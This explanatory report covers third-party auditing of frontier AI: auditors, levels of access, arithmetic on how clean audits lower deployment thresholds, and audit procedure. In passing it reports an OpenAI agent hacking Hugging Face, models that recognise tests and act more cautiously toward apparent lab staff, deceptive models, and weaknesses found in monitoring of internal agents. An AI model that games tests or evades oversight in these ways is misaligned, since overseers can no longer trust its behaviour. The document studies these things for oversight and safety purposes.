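# Third-party AI auditing: how audits affect when a system is safe to deploy, and why auditors differ in quality

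## What a third-party AI audit is and who carries one out

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body systematically examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, using non-public information, and reports its findings so that other people can rely on them. Older industries have long had similar checks. Outside accountants examine company books, and independent laboratories test the batteries in vacuum cleaners. Such checks are much less common in AI, and they focus on a handful of companies whose systems could do serious damage if criminals misused them or they behaved in ways nobody intended.

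The people who depend on AI systems mostly cannot check them. A hospital choosing a model or an insurer pricing a policy has only the developer's description of the results of its own safety tests. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that at the start of the year outsiders had to take the companies' word, since nobody forced the companies to run particular tests or to report them to a common standard. More openness would help only up to a point, because some of the relevant details would assist attackers, and others are trade secrets or mean little to non-experts (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). Companies already withhold parts of their analysis of how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon, for example. An auditor can examine the confidential material and tell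 everyone else whether the company's claims are accurate. How far others can rely on that statement depends on how much the auditor saw and how free they were to report it.

### The basic terms

"Assessment" is the broadest term and covers any attempt to find out what an AI system or its developer is like. A company carries out a first-party assessment itself. In 2018, for example, Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who examine algorithms, reserves "second-party" for paid contractors and "third-party" for outsiders who have no contract with the company. Writers on frontier AI call any outside body a third party. An outsider with no contract has no obligations to the company but sees only what the public sees, and getting more access usually means signing an agreement.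 By the 2022 definition, then, most of the deeper work on frontier AI is second-party work. The broader usage is now standard, so a "third-party" auditor may have a contract with the company, and that contract is one of the things worth asking about.

Evaluation, verification, auditing and certification are also distinct activities. An evaluation measures something, such as how many of a hundred hacking exercises a model completes. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, for example by comparing the computing power a company says it used to train a model with the records. An audit is broader than either and may include both. It draws on records, staff and technology to assure others that a company's statements are accurate or that the company meets a standard. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is close to an audit.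 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read a private version of the AI company's report alongside other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Certification is a formal statement that a product or organization meets a published standard. Many technology companies, for instance, are certified under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security.

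Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A frontier developer trains such systems from scratch or substantially extends what an existing one can do. Developers commonly release a new model with a system card, which is a report on the model's properties and risks. Many also publish a safety framework, a standing document that describes which dangerous capabilities the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Brundage and colleagues compare the system card to a financial statement because the company prepares it and someone else should check it.

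### Who does the work

The best-known assessors are small non-profits. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and now spends much of its effort reviewing companies' written arguments about risk. In early 2026, one of its staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research concentrates on whether models deceive the people running them. SecureBio covers biological risk, and Transluce specializes in examining models' internal workings instead of only their answers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo 15 to 20, and guess that a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on assessing frontier AI safety.

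Many commercial firms work in ordinary computer security, where developers already hire them for routine audits. Far fewer work in AI safety, though that is starting to change. Anthropic now lists the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many existing tests measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model writes code with security holes.

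Governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, and it publishes more about its methods than most of its counterparts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has substantially fewer resources. Both have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems the two bodies found.

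The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that develops standards and argues for audits. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. AVERI does not plan to take on audit clients, though Brundage mentions plans in *The Launch of AVERI* for a few pilot audits to show how auditing might work. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, a specialized insurer that writes its own standards and wants someone to check compliance with them.

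### From bias audits to frontier audits

Early algorithm audits tested for unfairness. In a much-cited 2016 case, ProPublica reporters, who had no contract with the vendor, analyzed a commercial score meant to predict which defendants would reoffend. They showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Vendors then began commissioning audits themselves, and some of these drew criticism. The recruitment company pymetrics let two academics, Wilson and Mislove, examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, then marketed the result as a third-party audit. Other researchers objected in an open letter that pymetrics had paid for the study and that several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, which sells a similar product, hired the audit firm ORCAA. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings and of requiring a non-disclosure agreement to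 see the full report. New York City nonetheless passed a law in 2021 that requires third-party audits of hiring systems. The field was still very small. Of the 152 people who answered the survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, only 56 had taken part in an audit.

With general-purpose models, concern shifted toward what a system might be able to do, such as help with a cyberattack or mislead its operators. Outside testers wanted access to models before release, which required permission. They were cautious about calling their work auditing. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a statement on METR's early work, denied that the group had meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. By October 2025, METR's work had become more extensive. To review Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents, sent the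 company written questions and interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first frontier AI audits and place it at the lowest of the four confidence levels they propose.

### The state of practice, and what changed in 2026

The same paper gives the fullest picture of the field, surveying practice at the end of 2025 under seven headings: reporting, access, rigor, standardization, continuous monitoring, scope, and scale and independence. Its more than forty authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, and they relied on their own experience where no published source existed. They are insiders who want more auditing, though few others would know the details.

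Evaluators' access has changed the most. At the end of 2025, most had "black-box" access, meaning they could send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. "White-box" access includes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Evaluators may also want things beyond the model itself, such as training data, internal documents or a version without the usual refusals. Even the deepest pilots that Brundage and colleagues knew of consisted only of testing through the ordinary interface, some documents, some chain of thought, a model variant without refusals, one staff interview and the company's private assurances on certain points.

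In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, and a month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team has six people, with company equipment and desks in the company's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement addresses a complaint about earlier ones. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents are as useless to auditors as none, because auditors mainly need people to talk to. He also worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff may find it hard to criticize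 them.

Reporting has improved less. In 2025 system cards often mentioned outside testers without naming them or explaining what they did, and Google DeepMind typically named none. Reports based on the new access are more detailed but have large gaps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could publish its top-level conclusions about risk, and it had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning. On the central question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, they must trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic, which is an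 improvement only to the extent that METR is competent and independent.

The 2025 survey found several obstacles to rigorous evaluation. Evaluators had weeks at most, and often only days, with a fraction of the developer's computing power and staff. They also faced severe limits on how many questions they could send, bugs that appeared only after hours of testing, and a provider that switched to a weaker model without notice when its servers were busy. More time inside the company should help with these practical problems, but it does less to resolve the scientific ones. A model may be capable of worse behavior than any test uncovers. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, with more cautious answers for employees of AI labs. This sometimes showed in older models' written reasoning, but no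 longer does in newer models'. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on it.

Common standards are also at an early stage. In 2025, each evaluator negotiated a separate confidential contract with each developer. That December, several evaluators formed the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard, AEF-1, covers the terms of such work. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard". Nine months later, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. The audited companies are partly to blame. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside work measures things and verifies little, partly because companies'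 claims are too vague to be proved wrong, and Cotra made the same complaint in September 2026. METR could disagree with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold only because Anthropic had committed to having one.

Outside tests used to be poorly timed. They usually examined only the finished model shortly before launch, and developers often changed their systems afterwards without inviting the testers back. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught a notorious failure that year, in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here because it is preparing to offer embedded evaluation, but the chronology supports its argument, since a test just before release comes too late for anything the model has already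 done inside the company. An embedded team can at least observe the system as it changes.

An audit can also cover more than the model. The 2025 assessments dealt overwhelmingly with models' capabilities in biology, chemistry, nuclear matters and hacking, and with whether models deceived people. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. METR's October work on how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic assessed the company itself, but it covered only one developer and one question.

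Third-party auditing is still weakest in scale and independence. At the end of 2025 participation was voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues had heard of no outside testing of a Chinese model before release. Since then companies have pledged in a White House accord to work with external auditors or evaluators, and three American states have laid a legal foundation for audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In September Curi still described the federal process as voluntary. She also reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the companies. METR says it takes no money from frontier labs, although they give it free use of their models.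 But one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended.

Such ties will keep arising while the field is this small, and the people it needs to grow are hard to find. Chiodo thinks an audit team must cover every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. Kahn noted that the few qualified people tend to get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing.

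## How an audit can lower the threshold for safe deployment

Good auditors are scarce, but their work could let a developer release a system with weaker evidence of safety from its own tests. Suppose those tests leave a 10% chance of a serious flaw, meaning a fault in the system or its safeguards that would make release unacceptable if it were known. That chance may well be too high for release. If a capable outsider then examines the system and finds nothing wrong, the chance falls, perhaps far enough to make release reasonable. Advocates of auditing make this point without numbers. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to allow more confident deployment, especially in high-stakes parts of the economy. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* argues that effective audits would make AI a less risky investment and so spread its benefits.

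The confidence a developer needs before an audit for a clean result to justify release has no established name, so this section calls it the "effective deployment threshold." Nobody knows the relevant quantities for a frontier model, so the arithmetic uses round numbers only as an illustration, but it shows which quantities matter and by how much.

### How much risk is worth taking

Let B be the benefit of releasing a sound system and L the loss from releasing a flawed one, both compared with not releasing at all. If p is the probability of a serious flaw, the average result of release is

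(1 − p) × B − p × L

and this is above zero when p is below B / (B + L). That fraction is the risk tolerance, the highest probability of a serious flaw at which release is still worth it. With B = 3 and L = 97 it comes to 3%, so the developer should be 97% confident that the system has no serious flaw. If the possible loss were ten times as large, the tolerance would drop to 0.3%.

The acceptable chance of a flaw depends heavily on whose losses count. A company that would bear only a tenth of the damage could set L at 9.7 and, by the same formula, accept a 24% chance of a flaw. That is a good reason for someone else to set the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which draws on the practice of older hazardous industries, describes regulators as the most legitimate choice. The formula also combines everyone's gains and losses into one sum, which many safety rules do not do. American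 oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for risks to people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

Some industries publish their limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators generally have to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. These figures describe how often harm may happen, whereas the 3% is the chance that a fault exists. Converting one into the other requires estimating how often a fault would lead to disaster, which is much easier for a jet engine than for a chatbot.

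Frontier AI has nothing this definite. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out the point at which severe risks would be intolerable, but the wording let them define it by what a model can do instead of by how likely harm is. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers most often use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. For example, a model that could help a novice make a pathogen might trigger stricter filters, but such a rule doesn't limit how likely a disaster can be once the filters are in place. One reason to use capability thresholds is that capabilities are much easier to measure than risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts this and recommends using probability limits mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds.

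### What a clean audit adds

An audit resembles a medical test that is sometimes wrong. Its detection rate, d, is the probability that it finds a serious flaw that is there. Its false alarm rate, f, is the probability that it fails a system with no serious flaw. Take 1,000 systems, of which 100 have a serious flaw, and an auditor with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate. The auditor catches 80 of the flawed systems and passes the other 20. Of the 900 sound systems, 90 fail and 810 pass. That makes 830 passes, including 20 flawed systems, or 2.4%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the result for any starting point:

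probability of a flaw after a clean audit = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

A pass from an auditor who catches half of the flaws leaves a 5.8% risk, and a pass from one who catches a fifth leaves 9.0%, only slightly below the original 10%. If the developer tolerates a risk of at most 3%, only a pass from the auditor who catches 80% of flaws is enough to justify deployment. In this example, an auditor needs to catch about 75% of flaws for a pass to bring the risk down to 3%.

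Finding the effective deployment threshold means working backwards from the 3%. The calculation is simplest in odds, the chance of a flaw divided by the chance of none. A clean audit multiplies the odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f), so the highest odds that it can bring within tolerance are

B/L × (1 − f)/(1 − d)

For the 80% auditor, this is 3/97 × 0.9/0.2, or about 0.139, which corresponds to a 12.2% probability of a flaw. The developer therefore needs to be 87.8% confident before the audit that there is no flaw, compared with 97% without an audit.

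| Detection rate (false alarm rate 10%) | Risk of a serious flaw after a clean audit, starting from 10% | Confidence needed before the audit, for a 3% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 10% | 97% |
| 20% | 9.0% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 94.7% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 87.8% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 64.2% |

The developer still needs 97% confidence at release, but a passed audit can supply part of it, which lowers the threshold that the developer's own evidence must meet. A weak audit lowers it very little. Raising the auditor's detection rate from 20% to 50% lowers the threshold by about 2 percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 95% lowers the threshold by almost 24, because the share of flaws the auditor misses falls by three quarters. An auditor who failed one system in ten at random would have a detection rate and a false alarm rate of 10% each, so a pass would provide no evidence of safety.

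The developer also needs to know the auditor's detection rate. A developer that thinks its auditor has an 80% detection rate, when the rate is 50%, will release at a 5.8% risk while believing the risk is 2.4%. Anyone who cannot tell the two auditors apart has to assume that the risk after a pass from either is somewhere between those figures.

Even the 80% audit brings only a modest gain. At a 10% risk, releasing without an audit would lose 7 units on average, so the developer should withhold the system and gain nothing. Auditing first and releasing only after a pass yields an average of 0.49 units per system examined, before paying the auditor. If the developer knew exactly which systems were flawed, the average would be 2.7. Most of the shortfall comes from the 20 flawed systems that pass the audit, and the rest from the 90 sound ones that fail. Because more sound systems fail than flawed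 ones (90 versus 80), a developer whose system fails has good reason to investigate before abandoning it.

### Repairs, deterrence, monitoring and rivals

So far the audit has only sorted systems into those to release and those to hold back, but a developer will also try to fix what the auditor finds. Suppose it fixes nine out of ten serious flaws without harming the sound systems. Of the 170 systems that failed, 8 would still have a serious flaw. That lowers the share from 47% to 4.7%, which is still above the tolerance, so these systems need a second examination before release. The developer may also train a model until it passes the auditor's test without fixing the underlying fault, a kind of overfitting that Apollo Research lists among the limits of audits. Apollo Research also sees a longer-term benefit in discovering a model's dangerous aims before release, because the developer can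 then change its training methods and test the result, and it may not get that chance after release.

Apollo Research suggests that an audit may have an effect before it starts, because a lab that expects to lose money or reputation by failing it may be more cautious during training. This would bring systems closer to the threshold without changing it. If the extra care halved the share of flawed systems from 10% to 5%, a pass from the 50% auditor would leave a risk of 2.8%, which is within the tolerance. A mediocre auditor might therefore be good enough for a careful company. However, no measurements support the suggestion, and a company that knows which flaws its auditor tends to miss has little reason to take more care to avoid those flaws.

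Monitoring after release can reduce the loss from a flaw, because a flaw caught within a week usually does less damage than one that goes unnoticed for six months. If monitoring halved the loss from 97 to 48.5, the risk tolerance would rise from 3% to 5.8%, and even a pass from the 50% auditor would barely justify release. Monitoring also shows when an audit is out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the surrounding software, and users change what they do with the models. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions end. However, early discovery does not reduce some losses, such as the theft of a model's weights, which cannot be undone.

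Limiting access at first can reduce the loss as well. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues propose an audit whenever a developer wants to give a system more users or more means of acting on the world, such as internet access. If a trial with a few trusted researchers offered a benefit of 0.3 and risked a loss of 2.2, the tolerance would be 12%. A developer with a 10% risk could start the trial immediately and use the results as evidence when it asked to widen access.

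Audits might also ease a race between developers. A company that fears falling behind a less careful rival expects to lose something by waiting. If that loss is 5, in the same units as before, releasing looks better than waiting whenever 3 − 100p is above −5, so the company will accept a risk of up to 8% instead of 3%. An auditor whom both companies trusted could confirm to each that the other was also waiting for its tests, which would remove much of the pressure to release. This works only if both would rather wait together than race. If a company expects to gain by releasing while its rival waits, it would also need to face a penalty for doing so. The auditor would have to know about the models each company uses only internally, as well as its public products. This reasoning is plausible but remains theoretical.

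### Inspected welds and thinner walls

Engineers have long accepted a similar trade with pressure vessels, which are closed tanks that hold gas or liquid under pressure and whose welded seams are potential weak points. The code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) assigns each seam a "joint efficiency", which Hexagon's *Joint Efficiency for Longitudinal Seams*, a manual for design software, describes as a measure of inspection quality. A seam generally gets 1.00 if inspectors X-ray its full length, 0.85 if they X-ray only selected spots and 0.70 if they take no X-rays. The value also depends on the type of weld, so the full American range is 1.0 to 0.45, according to *Assessment of Safety Equivalency* (Antaki, 2024), which compares the American and European codes.

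The number goes straight into the calculation of wall thickness. For a cylindrical tank, the minimum is

t = PR / (SE − 0.6P)

where P is the pressure, R the inner radius, S the stress that the steel may carry and E the joint efficiency. Take a tank with a radius of 500 mm, a pressure of 2 megapascals and an allowable stress of 138 megapascals. With full X-rays the wall can be 7.3 mm thick. With spot X-rays it must be 8.6 mm, and with none 10.5 mm, or 43% thicker than the fully inspected wall. For an AI system, the counterpart of the thicker wall is more evidence of safety before the audit, or a wider safety margin such as restricted access.

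The code limits the trade between inspection and steel thickness in ways that would suit AI too. Makers of tanks for lethal substances must X-ray the main seams in full, and cannot use thicker steel as a substitute. Thorough inspection of one seam also earns less credit if another goes unexamined. In Hexagon's example, a tank's lengthwise seams get at most 0.85, even after full X-rays, if its circumferential seams receive none. By the same logic, a thorough test of a model would earn only partial credit if nobody had checked the company's security. When inspectors find a crack, the maker must repair the weld and have it examined again. Under the European code, Antaki notes, one defective weld in a sample leads to checks on two more, and a defect in either leads to checks on every weld. An outside inspector normally verifies that each ASME vessel meets the requirements, according to a 1990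 guide by NIST, the US standards agency.

Weld inspectors know more about their own methods than AI auditors do, which weakens the comparison. They X-ray welds for familiar kinds of defect, such as cracks and incomplete fusion. ASME also has rules for demonstrating how well ultrasonic inspection systems perform, which are the subject of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII*. AI auditors have no comparable record. Steel tanks also change less after inspection than AI systems do, though they still deteriorate. NIST reported that inspections had found cracks and other damage in a considerable number of vessels in service, and that the ASME construction code had no explicit rules for maintaining the safety margin once a vessel was in use.

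### Where the argument could fail

The calculation depends on the auditor's detection rate, which nobody knows for the flaws that matter most. An auditor who is good at finding ways around a model's refusals may be poor at spotting a model that hides its aims. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that AI risks in general are hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to count, nobody has thought of some of the dangers, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. The paper therefore recommends that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them.

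A developer can still use the formula to work out how good the auditor would have to be. For a starting risk of 10%, the answer was about 75%. If neither the developer nor the auditor can defend a figure that high, the pass does not justify release. If the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%, a cautious developer will use 20%, at which the audit barely changes the threshold. Breaking the problem into parts can also help. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests asking separate assessors about each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the pathogen. Developers can set out all their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and auditors can then challenge the weakest step.

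Structural engineers also work with probabilities that they do not take literally. BSI's *EN 1990* (2002), the British edition of a European standard for buildings, sets a target for the main structural parts of an ordinary office building that corresponds to a failure probability of slightly less than 1 in 10,000 over fifty years. The standard calls such values notional because actual failures depend heavily on human error, which the calculation leaves out. Engineers can still use them to keep the safety of different designs consistent, partly because they have a long tradition of building to calibrate against, which AI developers lack. For rare catastrophic flaws, then, the formula is more useful for showing that a release is unjustified than for proving that one is safe.

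A developer might try to make up for weak auditors by hiring several. If two 50% auditors miss flaws independently of each other, two clean audits lower the risk from 10% to 3.3%, and a third lowers it to 1.9%. But if they all use the same methods and miss the same flaws, the second and third audits add nothing, and the risk stays at 5.8%. Some flaws may also be impossible to find with any existing method, for example because the model recognizes tests and behaves well during them. If three in ten serious flaws are of this kind, then even auditors who caught every other flaw and never raised a false alarm would pass 930 of 1,000 systems, and 30 of those would be flawed. That is a risk of 3.2%, which is still above the tolerance, and further audits would not lower it.

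Apollo Research argues for several independent audits whose errors are as uncorrelated as possible. For example, one team might test the model's behavior, another might study its internal workings, and a third might check the company's records and interview its staff. Money for a second audit is usually better spent on a different method than on repeating the first. If all the methods miss the same kind of problem, the developer has to limit the possible harm by restricting access or keeping the system away from dangerous tools until researchers find a better test.

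A pass could also make people less careful, an effect economists call risk compensation. A hospital that would have tested a model itself might skip the test because the model has passed an audit, and a developer might test less because it expects the auditor to catch any mistakes. In the example, there is little margin for either. After a pass from the 80% auditor, release is worthwhile only while the possible loss stays below about 121, so it would no longer be worthwhile if riskier uses raised the loss by a quarter without adding any benefit. A pass would also no longer justify release if the developer's carelessness raised the initial risk from 10% to above 12.2%. Apollo Research warns of false confidence and of "safety washing", or using audits to look safer than one is, but it does not estimate how large either effect would be.

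An audit is meant to justify uses of a system that were too risky before, so more use after an audit is a problem only when people rely on a pass for things the auditor never examined. A pass should name the version, users and uses it covers, and the developer should need a new audit to go beyond them, as Sharkey and colleagues propose for any expansion of what a system can reach. To keep the developer from cutting back its own tests, the auditor can refuse to start until it has seen their results.

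A developer that wants to release a system can also raise the tolerance by finding more benefits to count. Doubling B from 3 to 6 raises the tolerance from 3% to 5.8% without making the system safer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies have strong incentives to decide after the fact that a risk was acceptable, and it recommends fixing the limit in advance. But a company that cannot change a 3% limit still has an incentive to understate the risk, for example by claiming that it is 2%. The paper suggests bringing in outside assessors to make this harder.

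Many developers also judge a release by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticizes their inconsistent choice of baselines. If the baseline includes what rivals have already released, each release makes the next one look less dangerous. The total risk can then grow a lot even though each release seemed to add little.

The European building standard, which BSI treats as applicable in the UK until March 2028, recommends self-checking for structures such as greenhouses, where failure would do little harm, and third-party checks for grandstands and concert halls. When inspection is stricter than recommended, a designer may use a smaller safety factor for the strength of the materials. BSI specifies that this reduction only compensates for the better inspection, so the structure stays equally reliable. A rule for AI could include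 the same safeguard. It would fix the 3% before the audit began, and a good audit would reduce only the evidence the developer needed before deployment. Changing the 3% would be a separate decision, which someone other than the developer would have to make in public.

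## How an audit is carried out and how much confidence it gives

Two auditors can pass the same system after doing very different work. One may have typed questions into a chatbot for a week, while the other spent six months reading the company's incident reports. Brundage and colleagues propose a standard procedure that borrows from older industries. The auditor agrees on a scope with the company, gets access, runs tests, inspects records, interviews staff, lets the company correct factual errors, reports the findings, and follows up on repairs. An auditor could use this procedure to check a developer's claim that its safeguards stop people from using its model to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

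### Agreeing what to examine

The company provides its claims, its safety policies and a list of the laws that apply to it, and the auditor adds whatever good practice exists in the industry. They then sign a contract that sets out what the auditor will examine, which criteria the auditor will use, and who is responsible for what.

The ransomware claim first needs to be made more precise, because "stop" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that a competent programmer with no hacking experience, working for 40 hours on the public chatbot, will not obtain working ransomware. OpenAI asks for similar details when evaluators judge safeguards: the behavior they looked for, the safeguard settings, the method of attack, the software they used and the effort they allowed. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors register their tests and pass marks in advance, as scientists do,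 so that nobody can change the pass mark after seeing the results.

An audit with a badly chosen scope can reach the wrong conclusion about a company even if all its findings are correct. For example, the public chatbot may have excellent filters while a version built for one large customer has none. The model may refuse to write ransomware in one conversation but write its harmless-looking parts across several. Someone who steals the model's weights can run it without any filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to consider the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Sharkey and colleagues had earlier divided the work into five kinds of audit, covering the AI system, security, deployment, the design of training, and governance.

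Companies have reasons to prefer audits with a narrow scope, and some recent audits have been very narrow. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working in OpenAI's offices for six days, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The investigators were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

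Auditors and developers can disagree about an audit's scope even after they have agreed on it. In November 2026, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use. Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterization. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation for such disputes and want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected.

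### What each kind of access can show

An auditor with access only to the public interface can prove the ransomware claim false by getting the system to write one working program, but proving it true is much harder. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so this calculation understates the risk.

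Testing a version of the model without safeguards shows what the model could do if the filters failed. If that version can write ransomware, the safety claim depends entirely on the filters, whereas they matter much less if it cannot.

Reasoning traces help the auditor judge whether a model's good behavior in a test is likely to continue outside it. In May, Apollo Research (2026) noted that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all speculated in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. If a model refuses a request after such a remark, the refusal is weak evidence of how it treats real criminals. But the absence of a remark proves little, because a more capable model may notice the test without writing that down.

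Access to a model's internals can reveal things that its answers do not, but how much it helps depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access, data and computing power each one had. Seeing inside a simple classifier hardly helped the auditors measure whether it favored one group over another. Querying it more was more useful, because its outputs already contained the answer.

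In the second experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess, however many questions it asked, and scored 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Seeing all the model's internal layers raised the average score to roughly 0.7. Internals are also harder to fake than a single answer, because the developer would have to invent many layers of numbers that fit together.

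The third experiment tested for lies by four openly available language models. With 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, the auditor scored 0.92, slightly better than its 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98, and on most of the models further layers added little. A company might therefore be able to satisfy an auditor without handing over everything. However, auditors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie used in their training averaged only 0.67 on new kinds, even with full access and the most data. The exact figures may not apply to frontier models, since none was tested, but the drop is a good reason to distrust a lie detector trained on only one kind of lie.

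Auditors use training records and internal documents to examine the company's conduct. Training data can show whether the company trained the model on the auditor's test questions. Logs of computing power can suggest that the company has a large model it didn't mention. Minutes and release checklists show what the company decided, but auditors still have to check whether staff carried out those decisions.

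### Giving access without losing secrets

Giving auditors access to a model can also make it easier to steal. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model ended up on a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated how much each kind of access adds to risks such as theft of the model, tampering, and accounts that still work after the audit ends. Their paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, and draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and elsewhere.

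Hurel and colleagues rated permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because a malicious or hacked auditor could remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger. Even the public interface carries some risk, since a rival can train a copy on the model's answers. The researchers call their ratings indicative and expect to revise them. The ratings cover the risks of giving auditors access but leave out the flaws that auditors might miss without it. Google, which has an interest in how much access developers must give, supported the project.

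Most of the controls Hurel and colleagues recommend are ordinary computer security. The developer keeps the weights in a sealed-off environment from which nobody can export files, gives auditors hardware keys, and sets their accounts to expire automatically. Both sides vet the people involved and agree on how to destroy data and report leaks. Hurel and colleagues also call for a common vocabulary, which the field needs. They count a model's raw reasoning traces as gray-box access, for example, while Brundage and colleagues include them in a level of audit they describe as black-box.

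Brundage and colleagues also borrow methods from company takeovers, such as a "clean team" that may read confidential files but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A more technical option is to run the auditor's private tests on the developer's private model inside a secure chip, so that neither side sees the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

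Some security measures can interfere with an audit. Hurel and colleagues want someone to log auditors' sessions and review their queries, while Brundage and colleagues want to keep the developer from watching the tests, so that it cannot prepare its model for them. Both are possible only if the people who read the logs are separate from those who train the model. A developer can also avoid letting auditors alter a model by supplying a version with the safeguards already removed, but the auditors then need a way to check that it is otherwise the same model.

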